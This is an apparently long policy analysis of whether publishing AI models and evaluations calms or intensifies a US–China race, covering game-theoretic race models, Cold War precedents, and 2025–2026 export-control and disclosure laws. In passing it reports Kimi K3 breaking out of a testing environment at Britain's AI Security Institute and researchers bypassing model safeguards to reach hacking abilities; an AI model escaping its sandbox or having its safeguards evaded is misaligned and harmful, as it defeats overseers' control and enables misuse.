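3. Countries will agree to control a weapon only if each can see that nobody is preparing it in secret. For this they need access to one another's science, factories and military preparations.
4. The countries in the lead should offer openness first, because they have the most valuable information to offer.

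Bohr thought the offer would help even if the other side refused it. A government that refused, he wrote, would in effect be admitting that it doubted its own cause could withstand outside scrutiny.

Few leaders listened to Bohr. He put his case to Roosevelt in August 1944, but a month later Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the bomb secret and to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing to the Russians. The Korean War began 16 days after he published his open letter to the United Nations. A Russian translation did not appear until October 1985, according to Suvorov (1985), in *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*.

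The Soviet Union tried something like Bohr's idea soon afterwards. In an abstract for the Open World Conference (2025), a meeting about Bohr's letter, the physicist Frank von Hippel credits Evgeny Velikhov, Mikhail Gorbachev's adviser on nuclear arms control, with opening Soviet nuclear and missile-defence programmes to foreign scrutiny between 1986 and 1989. American seismologists, for example, set up instruments near the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan. Von Hippel argues that this openness helped end the arms race. It probably did, but Gorbachev already wanted to end it, so the openness was partly a result of better relations.

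The second step of Bohr's argument has good support. For example, the CIA's alarm over Soviet cybernetics grew out of having too little information. AI publication falls well short of the third step, because companies choose what to release and armies release almost nothing.

### Private information and war

Bohr never explained exactly how ignorance leads to conflict, but the political scientist James Fearon did so for war in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He started from the fact that war harms both sides, so there should always be a deal that both prefer to fighting.

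Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If both think each has an even chance of winning, each expects to get $30 from a war (half of $100, minus $20). Any split that gives each side more than $30 is better for both than fighting. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80. No split of $100 can give both sides $80, so they may fight.

Fearon argued that rational leaders disagree like this only when each knows something the other doesn't. They would both gain by sharing what they know, but each has reasons to mislead the other. A state may exaggerate its strength to get a better deal, or hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. Its rival knows this, and so ignores its announcements.

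In 1904, Japan attacked Russia and went on to win the war. Beforehand, Russian leaders had been almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff had put his own side's chances at about even. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. Fearon points out that the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced this, and that explaining how it planned to win could have ruined the plan.

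A rival can test downloadable weights instead of trusting the company's claims about the model. These tests reveal less about what the company is holding back, since it can release something weaker than its best model.

Fearon's argument is about war, so applying it to a technology race takes an extra step. If ignorance makes a government overestimate its rival, the government may spend more and test less than it otherwise would. Better information would then slow the race, provided it shows that the rival is less advanced than the government thought.

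Fearon also described a cause of war that better information can't remove. If one state is going to become much stronger, it can promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can force it to keep the promise, so the other state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. He called this a *commitment problem*. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's causes to advanced AI and gives more weight to the commitment problem. If that is right, accurate measurements of a rival's progress could be dangerous, because the weaker state would learn how little time it had left.

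### A race to the first powerful AI

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race between teams that can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has an ability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Its score is:

score = ability − safety

The team with the highest score builds the first AI, and only that team's precautions affect whether the AI is safe. If the team's safety level is 0.7, the AI works with probability 70 percent and causes a disaster with probability 30 percent.

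Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus *enmity*, a number between 0 and 1. If enmity is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if it is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more ability matters. If µ is 10, skimping on safety adds little to a team's chances of winning, but if µ is 0.5, a weak and reckless team can beat a strong and careful one.

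The researchers then looked for the *Nash equilibrium*, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. It depends on what the teams know:

| What each team knows | Safety level in equilibrium (never above 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | µ / (enmity × number of teams) |
| Only its own ability | own ability / (enmity × (number of teams − 1) + 1) |
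| Everyone's ability | for the strongest team, its lead over the next team / enmity |

Take two teams, with µ at 2 and enmity at 1.

If neither team knows its own ability or its rival's, both take full precautions. A team that cut its safety by 0.01 would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, which would add about 0.005 to its expected payoff. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it would run an extra 1 percent risk of disaster, which would lower its expected payoff by about 0.005. Since neither team gains by cutting safety, the risk of disaster is zero.

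If each team knows its own ability, it sets its safety level at half its ability. A weak team takes fewer precautions because it has little chance of winning otherwise. The stronger team always wins. Its ability averages 1.33, so its safety level averages 0.67, which leaves a 33 percent risk of disaster.

If both teams know both abilities, the stronger team's choice of safety level depends on the gap between them. Suppose the abilities are 1.6 and 1.5. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.8, the weaker one would cut its own to just below 0.7 and win, because losing is worth nothing to it. The stronger team therefore has to cut its safety to 0.1, where its rival could not overtake it even with no safety at all. The risk of disaster is then 90 percent. If the abilities were 1.6 and 0.4, the weaker team could never catch up, and the stronger one could take full precautions. If the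 stronger team knew only its own ability, it would run a 20 percent risk in both cases. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk when both know both abilities is 42 percent.

| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any ability | Each team knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

The second row shows why shared knowledge can be so harmful. A team that knows only its own ability cuts corners when it is weak, so the winner cuts corners only if both teams are weak (an ability below 2 out of 4), which happens 25 percent of the time. When each team also knows its rival's ability, the winner cuts corners whenever the gap between them is less than 1, which happens 44 percent of the time.

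Armstrong and colleagues concluded that more information increases the danger. But the third row shows that when skimping matters a lot and enmity is lower, two teams that know each other's abilities are safer than two that know only their own. In the model, it is always safest if nobody knows anything. In 2013 the researchers could plausibly say that AI developers were close to that state, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That is much less true now that companies measure every model on dozens of benchmarks, and they can't unlearn the results. The realistic choice is therefore between the last two columns, where secrecy is not always safer.

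The model also leaves out the agreements that Bohr hoped openness would make possible. Its teams can't sign any, so information can only help them compete. The researchers mention in a footnote that secrecy can make it harder to build trust and reach agreements. Their model is a serious objection to the idea that seeing a rival's progress always calms a race, but it doesn't refute Bohr's case for openness.

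### How much a small lead matters

In that model a tiny lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped this assumption. They modelled two states in which the leader only has a better chance:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here *lead* is the difference between the two states' scores, *e* is the constant 2.718, and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race, or how reliably the higher score wins. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62 percent of the time if *m* is 5 and 88 percent of the time if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance of winning approaches 100 percent, and the model approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues.

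In the plotted example, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, when *m* was above about 6, races in which both states knew each other's abilities were riskier than races in which each knew only its own. Below that, they were safer. When luck plays a large part, two closely matched states gain little by cutting corners on safety, so they stop. A state that knows it is far behind also has less reason to take risks. Races in which neither state knew any abilities were still at least as safe as races in which each knew only its own.

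They also found that the danger rises when the loser's carelessness can cause harm too. This probably describes AI better than a race in which only the winner can cause harm, because a company in third place can still release a dangerous model.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe an earlier model in which a large gap between rivals raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is only moderately hostile leaves a risky technology alone until it catches up with the leader. A visible American lead might therefore reassure Washington but push a sufficiently hostile government in Beijing to take risks.

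Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with cases from the Cold War. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States saw that it was slightly behind and hurried its delayed programme. Its launch attempt in December failed, but it succeeded in January 1958. This fits the idea that seeing a close rival speeds up a race.

Their example of secrecy is intercontinental missiles. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviet Union had four such missiles to their 40. The researchers suggest that the United States might not have raced so hard if it had known the truth. But by their own figures it had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of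 them after learning the truth. Either the correct information came too late, or American leaders had other reasons to build.

Their account of the atomic bomb is also shaky. They argue that scientists published freely while nobody knew whether a bomb would work and became secretive as success looked more certain. But American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940 because they feared Germany, when estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb still ranged from one pound to 44 tons.

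The idea of decisiveness is still useful for AI. If the United States and China are selling similar products in a market where customers switch every few months, a small lead matters little, and seeing each other's progress should do limited harm. If the first country to automate AI research would pull away for good, even a small lead could be decisive. Leaders' beliefs about this matter more than the truth, because the same published test results could calm a government that sees AI as an industry and frighten one that sees it as a race with a permanent winner. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that hype about fast, certain progress can itself make a race more dangerous.

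### Too much to read

In all these models, information is a number that everyone reads correctly. A 1999 study by Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord, summarised in the Wilson Quarterly's *Too Much Information*, examined what happened when governments read the press during seven international crises, from the War of 1812 to the Chinese-Soviet border dispute of 1969. Neither side wanted war in any of them, yet four ended in war. Finel and Lord found that openness often made the crisis worse.

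In 1967, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, could read everything that Israeli politicians and newspapers said. The newspapers emphasised the most belligerent statements but also reported that Israelis disagreed about how to respond. Nasser concluded that he could safely prolong the crisis for political gain. In 1898, when Britain and France both claimed territory on the upper Nile, newspapers in each country highlighted the other's threats and played down its conciliatory remarks. The two governments avoided war because they negotiated in secret and France gave in.

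The study covers only seven crises, and the sample is biased because a dispute that openness settled early would never have become a crisis. But AI publication does have the problem that Finel and Lord describe. In July 2026 an analyst in Beijing could find an American source for nearly any view of Kimi K3, as the disagreement between Axios and Zvi showed.

### Being seen and being safe

Governments that agree to limit a weapon need some way to catch cheating, but the monitoring can expose them to attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this tradeoff has prevented most arms-control agreements.

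In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other rewards it for keeping the promise. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that cheating has a 10 percent chance of producing a new weapon in each round, and that the weapon would be worth 100 to the cheat. The temptation is then worth 10 per round. Spies and satellites alone might catch a failed attempt 5 percent of the time. Because a successful attempt also becomes known, the cheat has a 14.5 percent chance of losing the reward, which must therefore be worth about 69 to keep the state honest. If inspectors catch half of the failed attempts, the chance rises to 55 percent, and a reward of 18 is enough. (This ignores the cost of the weapon and the fact that people prefer to be paid sooner.)

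Inspections make an arms deal much easier to verify, but inspectors may also learn where to bomb. According to Coe and Vaynman, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections before the 2003 war because it feared that the United States would use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein, although it had no weapons programme to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers still managed to limit large warships, because spies could count them without inspections.

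An AI company that releases a model's weights lets foreigners measure the model without giving them access to its data centre, which avoids some of this conflict. Some danger remains, because anyone who has the weights can search the model at leisure for weaknesses, including ways to hijack it, and Chinese banks and government offices use some of the same models that foreigners can download.

Publication is also poor evidence that a state is keeping an agreement. Checking an agreement to limit AI would require an upper bound on a developer's ability, and a released model gives only a lower bound. Publication could help two governments decide whether they need an agreement, but they would need another way to check compliance.

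### The Smyth Report

A country can tell a rival about its missiles without handing any over, but it is harder to be open about a technology such as AI without sharing the technology itself.

Six days after bombing Hiroshima in August 1945, the United States published an account of how it had built the bomb. Henry Smyth, a Princeton physicist, had written it for the Army. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted to help citizens understand the new weapon and to show scientists which facts they could discuss in public. The report explained how the Americans had separated uranium and made plutonium, but not how they had made the plutonium bomb explode.

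By most accounts, a Soviet publisher had printed about 30,000 copies of the Smyth Report in Russian by early 1946. Soviet spies had already supplied far more detail, including a description of the plutonium bomb, but Beria let only a few people see the stolen documents. Thousands of engineers could read the report, learn which approaches had worked, and avoid some dead ends.

The first American printing mentioned that waste products in a reactor can absorb neutrons and slow it down, a serious practical problem. The later edition from Princeton University Press left this out, but by most accounts the Russian translators kept it. The Americans had probably shown the Soviets that the passage mattered by removing it.

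The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying saved it a year or two. It's hard to say how much the Smyth Report added to that, and even harder to say whether it affected the race. Eight days after the report appeared, Stalin ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, but the bombing of Hiroshima is enough to explain his order.

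Readers of the Smyth Report still had to build their own factories to make a bomb. Someone who downloads Kimi K3 has the finished model, although training a successor takes equipment and skill that the weights don't provide. Sputnik, which anyone with a radio could detect, showed that Soviet rockets were powerful but didn't help other countries build them. System cards and benchmark scores are closer to Sputnik, because they reveal more about what a model can do than about how to build it.

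The race model suggests that the risk from giving technology away depends on who does it. Suppose two teams have abilities of 1.8 and 1.0, and enmity is 1. If both teams know these values, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8, with a 20 percent risk of disaster. If the leader publishes a method that raises its rival's ability to 1.5, its lead shrinks to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70 percent. If the weaker team publishes instead, the leader may learn something and increase its lead, which lowers the risk. By this crude reasoning, Chinese companies' habit of releasing their best models while trailing is less dangerous than the same habit would be in American companies.

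Open weights also help new teams join the race. In the race model with µ at 2, enmity at 1 and all abilities known, going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 42 to 67 percent. The real effect is probably smaller, because most people who download an AI model adapt it for their own use and never compete to build the strongest AI.

A leader could instead trade its knowledge. *The IAEA Solution* analyses pacts in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue a particular dangerous technology. A company that publishes its model's weights gets no such promise in return.

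### The reaction to DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. On 26 January, the investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". The next day, the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Donald Trump said R1 was a wake-up call for American industry. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised the model and wrote that his company would "pull up some releases". Within days, some in Washington also called for cutting off Chinese AI.

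The dates suggest that many people reacted more to the story about R1 than to the evidence. The V3 technical report, with its caveat about the training cost, had been public since December. The official American evaluation, which could have corrected the exaggerations, came about eight months after the panic. Finel and Lord found a similar pattern in the crises they studied.

Altman's promise to bring forward some releases after R1 appeared is the best evidence that seeing a rival speeds up a race, but OpenAI would have released o3-mini and announced Stargate anyway. Altman had said on 17 January that o3-mini, OpenAI's next reasoning model, was a couple of weeks away, and it came out on 31 January. Stargate, the huge data-centre project that OpenAI and its partners announced on 21 January, must also have been in preparation before R1 appeared.

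The race models predict that companies will cut safety work, which is harder to see than spending. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to check new models, instead of the months it had once given them, and that people involved blamed competition. The same month OpenAI said it might relax its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. This is roughly how a team in the race models would behave. But OpenAI was also competing with Google and Anthropic, which were closer rivals than DeepSeek, so nobody can say how much of this pressure came from China.

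### The reaction to Kimi K3

Eighteen months later, testers reacted much faster.

| Date in July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 | Moonshot launches K3 |
| 17 | Axios declares that China has erased the American lead |
| 22 | The White House science adviser accuses Moonshot of copying Claude |
| 23 | The British and American governments publish their test of K3's hacking ability |
| 27 | Moonshot publishes the weights |

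Calls to restrict Chinese models also came within days of the launch.

The weights can't have caused the alarm, because only Moonshot's partners could download them at that point. Journalists relied on the company's claims, a public leaderboard and a service that anyone could try. A closed model with the same scores would presumably have caused the same headlines. The official test also took place before the public could download the weights. These events are therefore good evidence of how people react to a strong rival model, but not of what openness adds.

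They do show that governments can produce a fairly good correction within a week. K3 was far behind the leading American models at hacking. But the correction doesn't seem to have changed many minds, judging by Qian's complaint about Washington and the House committee's November report, which was no calmer.

The test didn't reassure everyone, with good reason. It covered only hacking, while Axios was writing about AI in general. It also had one alarming result: K3 completed one attack on the simulated network. The test could comfort people who feared China would win the race, but not those who feared criminals would get a free hacking tool. Most arguments for restricting Chinese models are about misuse, dependence or theft, and those concerns apply even though K3 was some months behind.

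The K3 case doesn't show whether Washington would have reacted more strongly without the official test. American companies also don't publish enough about their schedules for outsiders to tell whether they shortened their safety testing in response.

If the British and American report contributed to Moonshot's later decision to limit the hacking ability of K3's successor, a rival's published test led a company to take more care. The race models can't represent this effect because the teams in them learn about one another's strength but never their mistakes.

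## Laws that limit or require publication

Companies have decided most of what American and Chinese analysts can read about each other's AI, but governments can overrule them by restricting or requiring publication. In October 2026, China proposed licences for the weights of its largest models. California has required the largest AI developers to publish safety documents since January 2026.

### Open research in American law

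In the early 1980s, Reagan administration officials worried that American science was helping the Soviet Union build weapons. In August 1982, the Defense Department objected to papers planned for an optics conference in San Diego, and by most accounts their authors withdrew about 100 of them at the last minute.

The National Academy of Sciences had asked Dale Corson, a physicist and former president of Cornell University, to lead a panel on the problem. The panel published *Scientific Communication and National Security* that September. Its members agreed that the Soviet Union had acquired a great deal of American technology, but they thought very little of it had come from open science. They also thought that the country gained more from the speed of open research than it would from secrecy. They recommended controls on unclassified university research only if it met all of these conditions:

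- The technology is developing rapidly and moves quickly from the laboratory into use.
- It has direct military uses, or it has both civilian and military uses and concerns production methods.
- The Soviet Union would soon gain a significant military benefit from it.
- The United States is the only source, or the other countries that have it guard it equally well.

AI research easily meets the first condition and usually the second. Most published AI methods fail the last one, because Chinese laboratories publish similar work. If the United States had banned papers on mixture-of-experts models, engineers in Hangzhou would have lost little, since DeepSeek, which is based there, did much to popularise the design. The training recipes of the best closed American models might meet all four conditions, but the companies already keep them secret.

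In September 1985 President Reagan made the panel's main idea official policy in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive keeps the results of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and requires the government to classify any such research it wants to keep secret. *Fundamental research* means basic and applied work that scientists would ordinarily publish, not a company's private research and product development. The directive covers research that the government pays for, so it protects a university paper on AI safety better than it protects OpenAI's work.

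The Commerce Department's export regulations similarly exclude technology or software that its owner has made available to the public without limits on passing it on, for example by posting it on an open website. An American researcher can therefore post a paper that Chinese military engineers will read, but may need a licence to email them an unpublished design.

The US government has sometimes treated published material as an export. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn send abroad an encryption textbook with computer code printed in it, but not a floppy disk containing the same code, even though anyone abroad could buy the book and type the code in. The government had dropped most of these controls by 2000. Distinguishing a description from a working copy made little sense for a few pages of code, but it makes more sense for AI because nobody can type in 2.8 trillion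 weights.

### Model weights as an export

The United States first imposed export controls specifically on model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *AI diffusion rule*. The rule mainly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

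The rule did not control published weights, or any closed model less powerful than the strongest open-weight model. If a Chinese company had published the weights of a model trained with three times as many operations as the threshold, American companies could have exported closed models trained with up to that many operations without a licence. The exemption for closed models was close to the Corson panel's last condition, because there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download.

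BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). It formally rescinded the rule, including the control on weights, in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The replacement again covers chips, and requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that rents computing power equivalent to more than roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips to companies based in China or certain other countries. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. The law firm WilmerHale called the new rule a significant exception to that advice in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

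In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated access to a model as an export. It ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreigner use its Mythos and Fable models, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff in the United States. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

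Two weeks later the department exempted selected partners from the order for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions on both models (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Read literally, the original order applied to British government testers as well as hackers in Shanghai. A single letter had shut every foreign tester out of two leading models, though the order lasted only 18 days.

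### American proposals against Chinese models

American politicians have also proposed keeping Chinese models out of the country. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Journalists pointed out that the bill, as written, might have made downloading DeepSeek's weights punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In June 2025 members of both parties proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, a narrower bill to stop federal agencies from using AI from China and a few other countries, with exceptions for research and testing. Congress had passed neither bill by the end of 2025.

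In 2026 the case for restrictions grew stronger. The security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries, and Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to Ding and Anderson. Proposals after K3's launch ranged from faster government assessments to sanctions. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reported that Z.ai was still selling its models through American cloud services such as Amazon's in October. American sanctions were still only a possibility that month. Any bill the current Congress hasn't passed lapses when its term ends in early January 2027.

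A ban on government use would have little effect on testing if CAISI kept an exception, as it would under the No Adversarial AI Act. A ban on imports would affect universities most, including researchers like Arditi's team, who needed Chinese weights to study how models refuse requests. Some sanctions would hardly affect testing. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, on a list of companies that Americans can't supply without a licence. The listing restricted what Zhipu could buy but didn't stop Americans from downloading its models, and CAISI tested GLM-5.2 eighteen months later.

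A general ban on downloads would also be hard to enforce. Thousands of computers already hold copies of popular weights, and foreign websites would keep offering them. Law-abiding laboratories would probably lose access before criminals did.

### China's Announcement 48

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48. It included a draft proposal to add 40 technologies to the *Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export*, which China has kept since 2001. Of the 40, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar panels. The ministries asked for comments on the draft by 15 November.

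The other part took effect the same day. Until the final catalogue comes into force, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register with the Commerce Ministry, even if the export has already begun. Companies judge for themselves whether they are covered. They must register before they:

- transfer ownership of the technology to a foreigner
- license it for use abroad, which includes licensing a model's weights
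- let the technology's owner or controller become a foreign one
- do anything else the ministry later adds to the list.

ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that had imposed registration while the new entries were still in draft. It linked the rule on foreign control to Manus, a startup that moved from China to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. The Chinese government later had the deal reversed. The registration form has questions about who will receive the technology, what they will use it for, and any exports made without a contract. ChinaTalk thought the last question might refer to open-source releases, where the developer has no contract with whoever downloads the files.

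### What the draft would control

A company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

1. The developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion weights.
3. It ranks among the world's top ten at the time of export.

Core technology includes weights, source code and methods for making training more efficient, so a company could need a licence to export even part of a model.

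Epoch AI estimates that no released Chinese model had met the first test by 20 October. The mixture-of-experts design makes the size test matter more. By the rule of thumb, Moonshot would have had to train K3 on some 160 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, because the model uses so few of its weights at a time. That is more than five times the larger amount considered earlier. Using Epoch AI's data, ChinaTalk counted four Chinese models with more than 2 trillion weights: K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, which came out a month later, would be a fifth if the company's figure of 2.4 trillion is right.

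The ranking test is much vaguer, as the ministries didn't name a leaderboard. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised skill, safety, training efficiency or how often people around the world use it. There are dozens of rankings, some as narrow as a single test of finding website flaws, in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first of seven models. To be safe, a company would probably have to assume that any good model is covered.

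Other entries cover training data. Companies could not export models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and would need a licence to export models trained on "important data", which regulators define broadly as information that could harm national security, the economy or public safety if leaked. The draft exempts models with no more than 0.1 percent important data if they meet further conditions, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）*, an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026). The law firms treat the data and size tests as separate, so a company could need a licence under either, although The Straits Times described them as a single requirement.

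The draft bans exports of some AI technology that writes malicious code and restricts technology that helps people find software flaws, which can be exported only with a licence. The easier licences described below are available only for restricted technology, so if officials decided that a model's hacking ability put it in the banned group, its developer would have no legal way to release the weights.

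### Services, downloads and automatic licences

China's Commerce Ministry said in published answers to reporters that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. The same model can therefore be exempt or controlled, depending on how foreigners access it.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| They send requests to the company's servers through an app or API | Not controlled |
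| They run a lightweight version on their own device | Not controlled |
| The company runs the model on its own servers abroad | Automatic licence |
| The company gives a foreign customer the weights to run | Licence needed |
| The company posts new weights for anyone to download | Automatic licence |
| The weights or methods are already public | Not controlled |

The ministry promised that a company could export under an automatic licence almost as soon as it reported the export. Under the ordinary procedure in China's existing regulations, officials have up to 30 working days to consider an application and, after the parties sign a contract, another 15 to issue the licence. That procedure would hardly work for an open release, because a company can't sign a contract with everyone who might download a file.

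The exemption for public technology covers K3, whose weights are already out, but not successors that haven't been released. ChinaTalk noted that this gives companies a reason to release large models before the final catalogue takes effect. If they do, foreign testers might get more Chinese weights for a few months.

The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal warned companies that the duty to register was already law, while the promised exemptions and easy licences were still in draft. A company that posts the weights of a listed model during this period has to register first, despite the ministry's promises.

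### The first registrations

On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". The companies had not immediately replied to questions, and The Next Web had not verified the claim (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, The Next Web).

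If the claim is true, registration can take less than a week. But DeepSeek's models were all under 2 trillion weights and no MiniMax model was on the list of four, so these cases are weak evidence of how officials would treat a model the size of K3. The post also described companies receiving a right to release models, as if officials could have refused, although a registration system only records exports. The social-media account may just have worded this loosely, or officials may already be treating registration as permission.

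The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, still described the catalogue as a proposal, so Chinese companies were registering without knowing the rules' final scope. Two weeks earlier, the law firm Akin had noted in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that the technologies and activities covered weren't settled and that officials hadn't published all the details of the easier licences.

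### A brake or a filing system

Chinese state media present the proposal as a formality. In Global Times' *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences called the revision routine and wrote that open-source releases would get "immediate approval upon filing." The draft largely supports this reading. It gives open releases special treatment instead of requiring an ordinary licence for all weights, and a government that wanted to stop open releases wouldn't need to write exceptions for them.

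Others see this as a restriction. Ryan Etzcorn of the consultancy Ankura told The Straits Times that it was "more than routine maintenance". The newspaper expected the size limit to hamper Chinese laboratories because they are training ever larger models. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with 5 to 10 trillion weights, well above the limit. Within a few years the limit could apply to nearly every leading Chinese release.

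China added algorithms to the catalogue in 2020, after Donald Trump threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business. The change gave Beijing a say in any sale. Officials could use the new entries in the same way, approving open releases automatically for years and then delaying one model during a trade dispute without writing a new law.

For now, the rule seems to work as a filing system, though that depends on officials continuing to approve releases. The first release under the final catalogue of a model with more than 2 trillion weights will be a much better test than the registrations of DeepSeek and MiniMax. If that model's weights appear within days of its launch, as K3's did, the rule is mostly paperwork. Alibaba had commercial reasons to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights, so that decision doesn't settle the question.

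### Using a model without examining it

Under the draft, foreigners could always use a Chinese model through its developer's service, but might need official approval to get the weights. This would matter little to a business customer but a lot to a foreign tester, who would see only the model's answers through the service and would need the weights to examine the model itself.

The British and American governments got a useful estimate of K3's hacking ability before its weights were public. But testers who can use a model only through a service can't retrain it to see what a criminal could make it do, or study what happens inside it when it refuses a request.

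Chinese testers of the best American models are already in a worse position than this, because OpenAI and Anthropic block customers in China. A strict version of Announcement 48 would bring American testers closer to that position, but Chinese companies want foreign customers and would have little reason to block them.

### Laws that compel disclosure

Some governments now require AI developers to publish information about their models. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report with a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The state can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, including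 for materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state, while California usually gives them 15 days. The European Union's AI Act covers all providers of general-purpose models on the European market, including Chinese ones, and requires them to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of the largest models must also assess serious risks and report to the EU's AI Office, mostly in confidence.

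| Rule | Computing threshold | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Extra safety duties and reports to the AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Public safety documents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Public safety documents and fast incident reports |
| American diffusion rule (rescinded) | 10²⁶ operations | Licence to export closed weights |
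| China's draft catalogue | 10²⁶ operations, or the size or ranking test | Licence to export weights |

The state lawmakers wanted to protect their own residents and probably gave little thought to readers in Beijing, but anyone can read a document on a public website. A safety framework is a signal in Jervis's sense, since a company can easily write one that it doesn't follow. The risk of a fine and a state investigation for false statements should make these documents a little more trustworthy. A $1 million fine is tiny for a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so the embarrassment of being caught may matter more.

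SB 53 probably won't give Americans any information about Chinese laboratories for now, because no released Chinese model is thought to have reached the law's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. China's regulators require companies to assess the safety of public chatbots before launch, but mostly publish only the names of approved services. American analysts therefore have to rely on whatever Chinese companies choose to release, without the kind of legally required safety documents that Chinese analysts can read from American companies.

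The EU's rule on training content could help Americans more, because they can't tell from a model's weights what it was trained on. The rule requires a summary that names the main data collections and the most heavily used websites. A tester could use the summary to look for contamination, but it is too general to show whether a particular benchmark question was in the data.

SB 53 still lets companies withhold trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity or national security, as long as they describe what kind of information they withheld and why. Reports of safety incidents go to California's emergency services office and are exempt from the state's public-records law. The office will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027, so a rival government could learn that an American company had a serious incident, but not which company.

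## What would be lost if publication stopped

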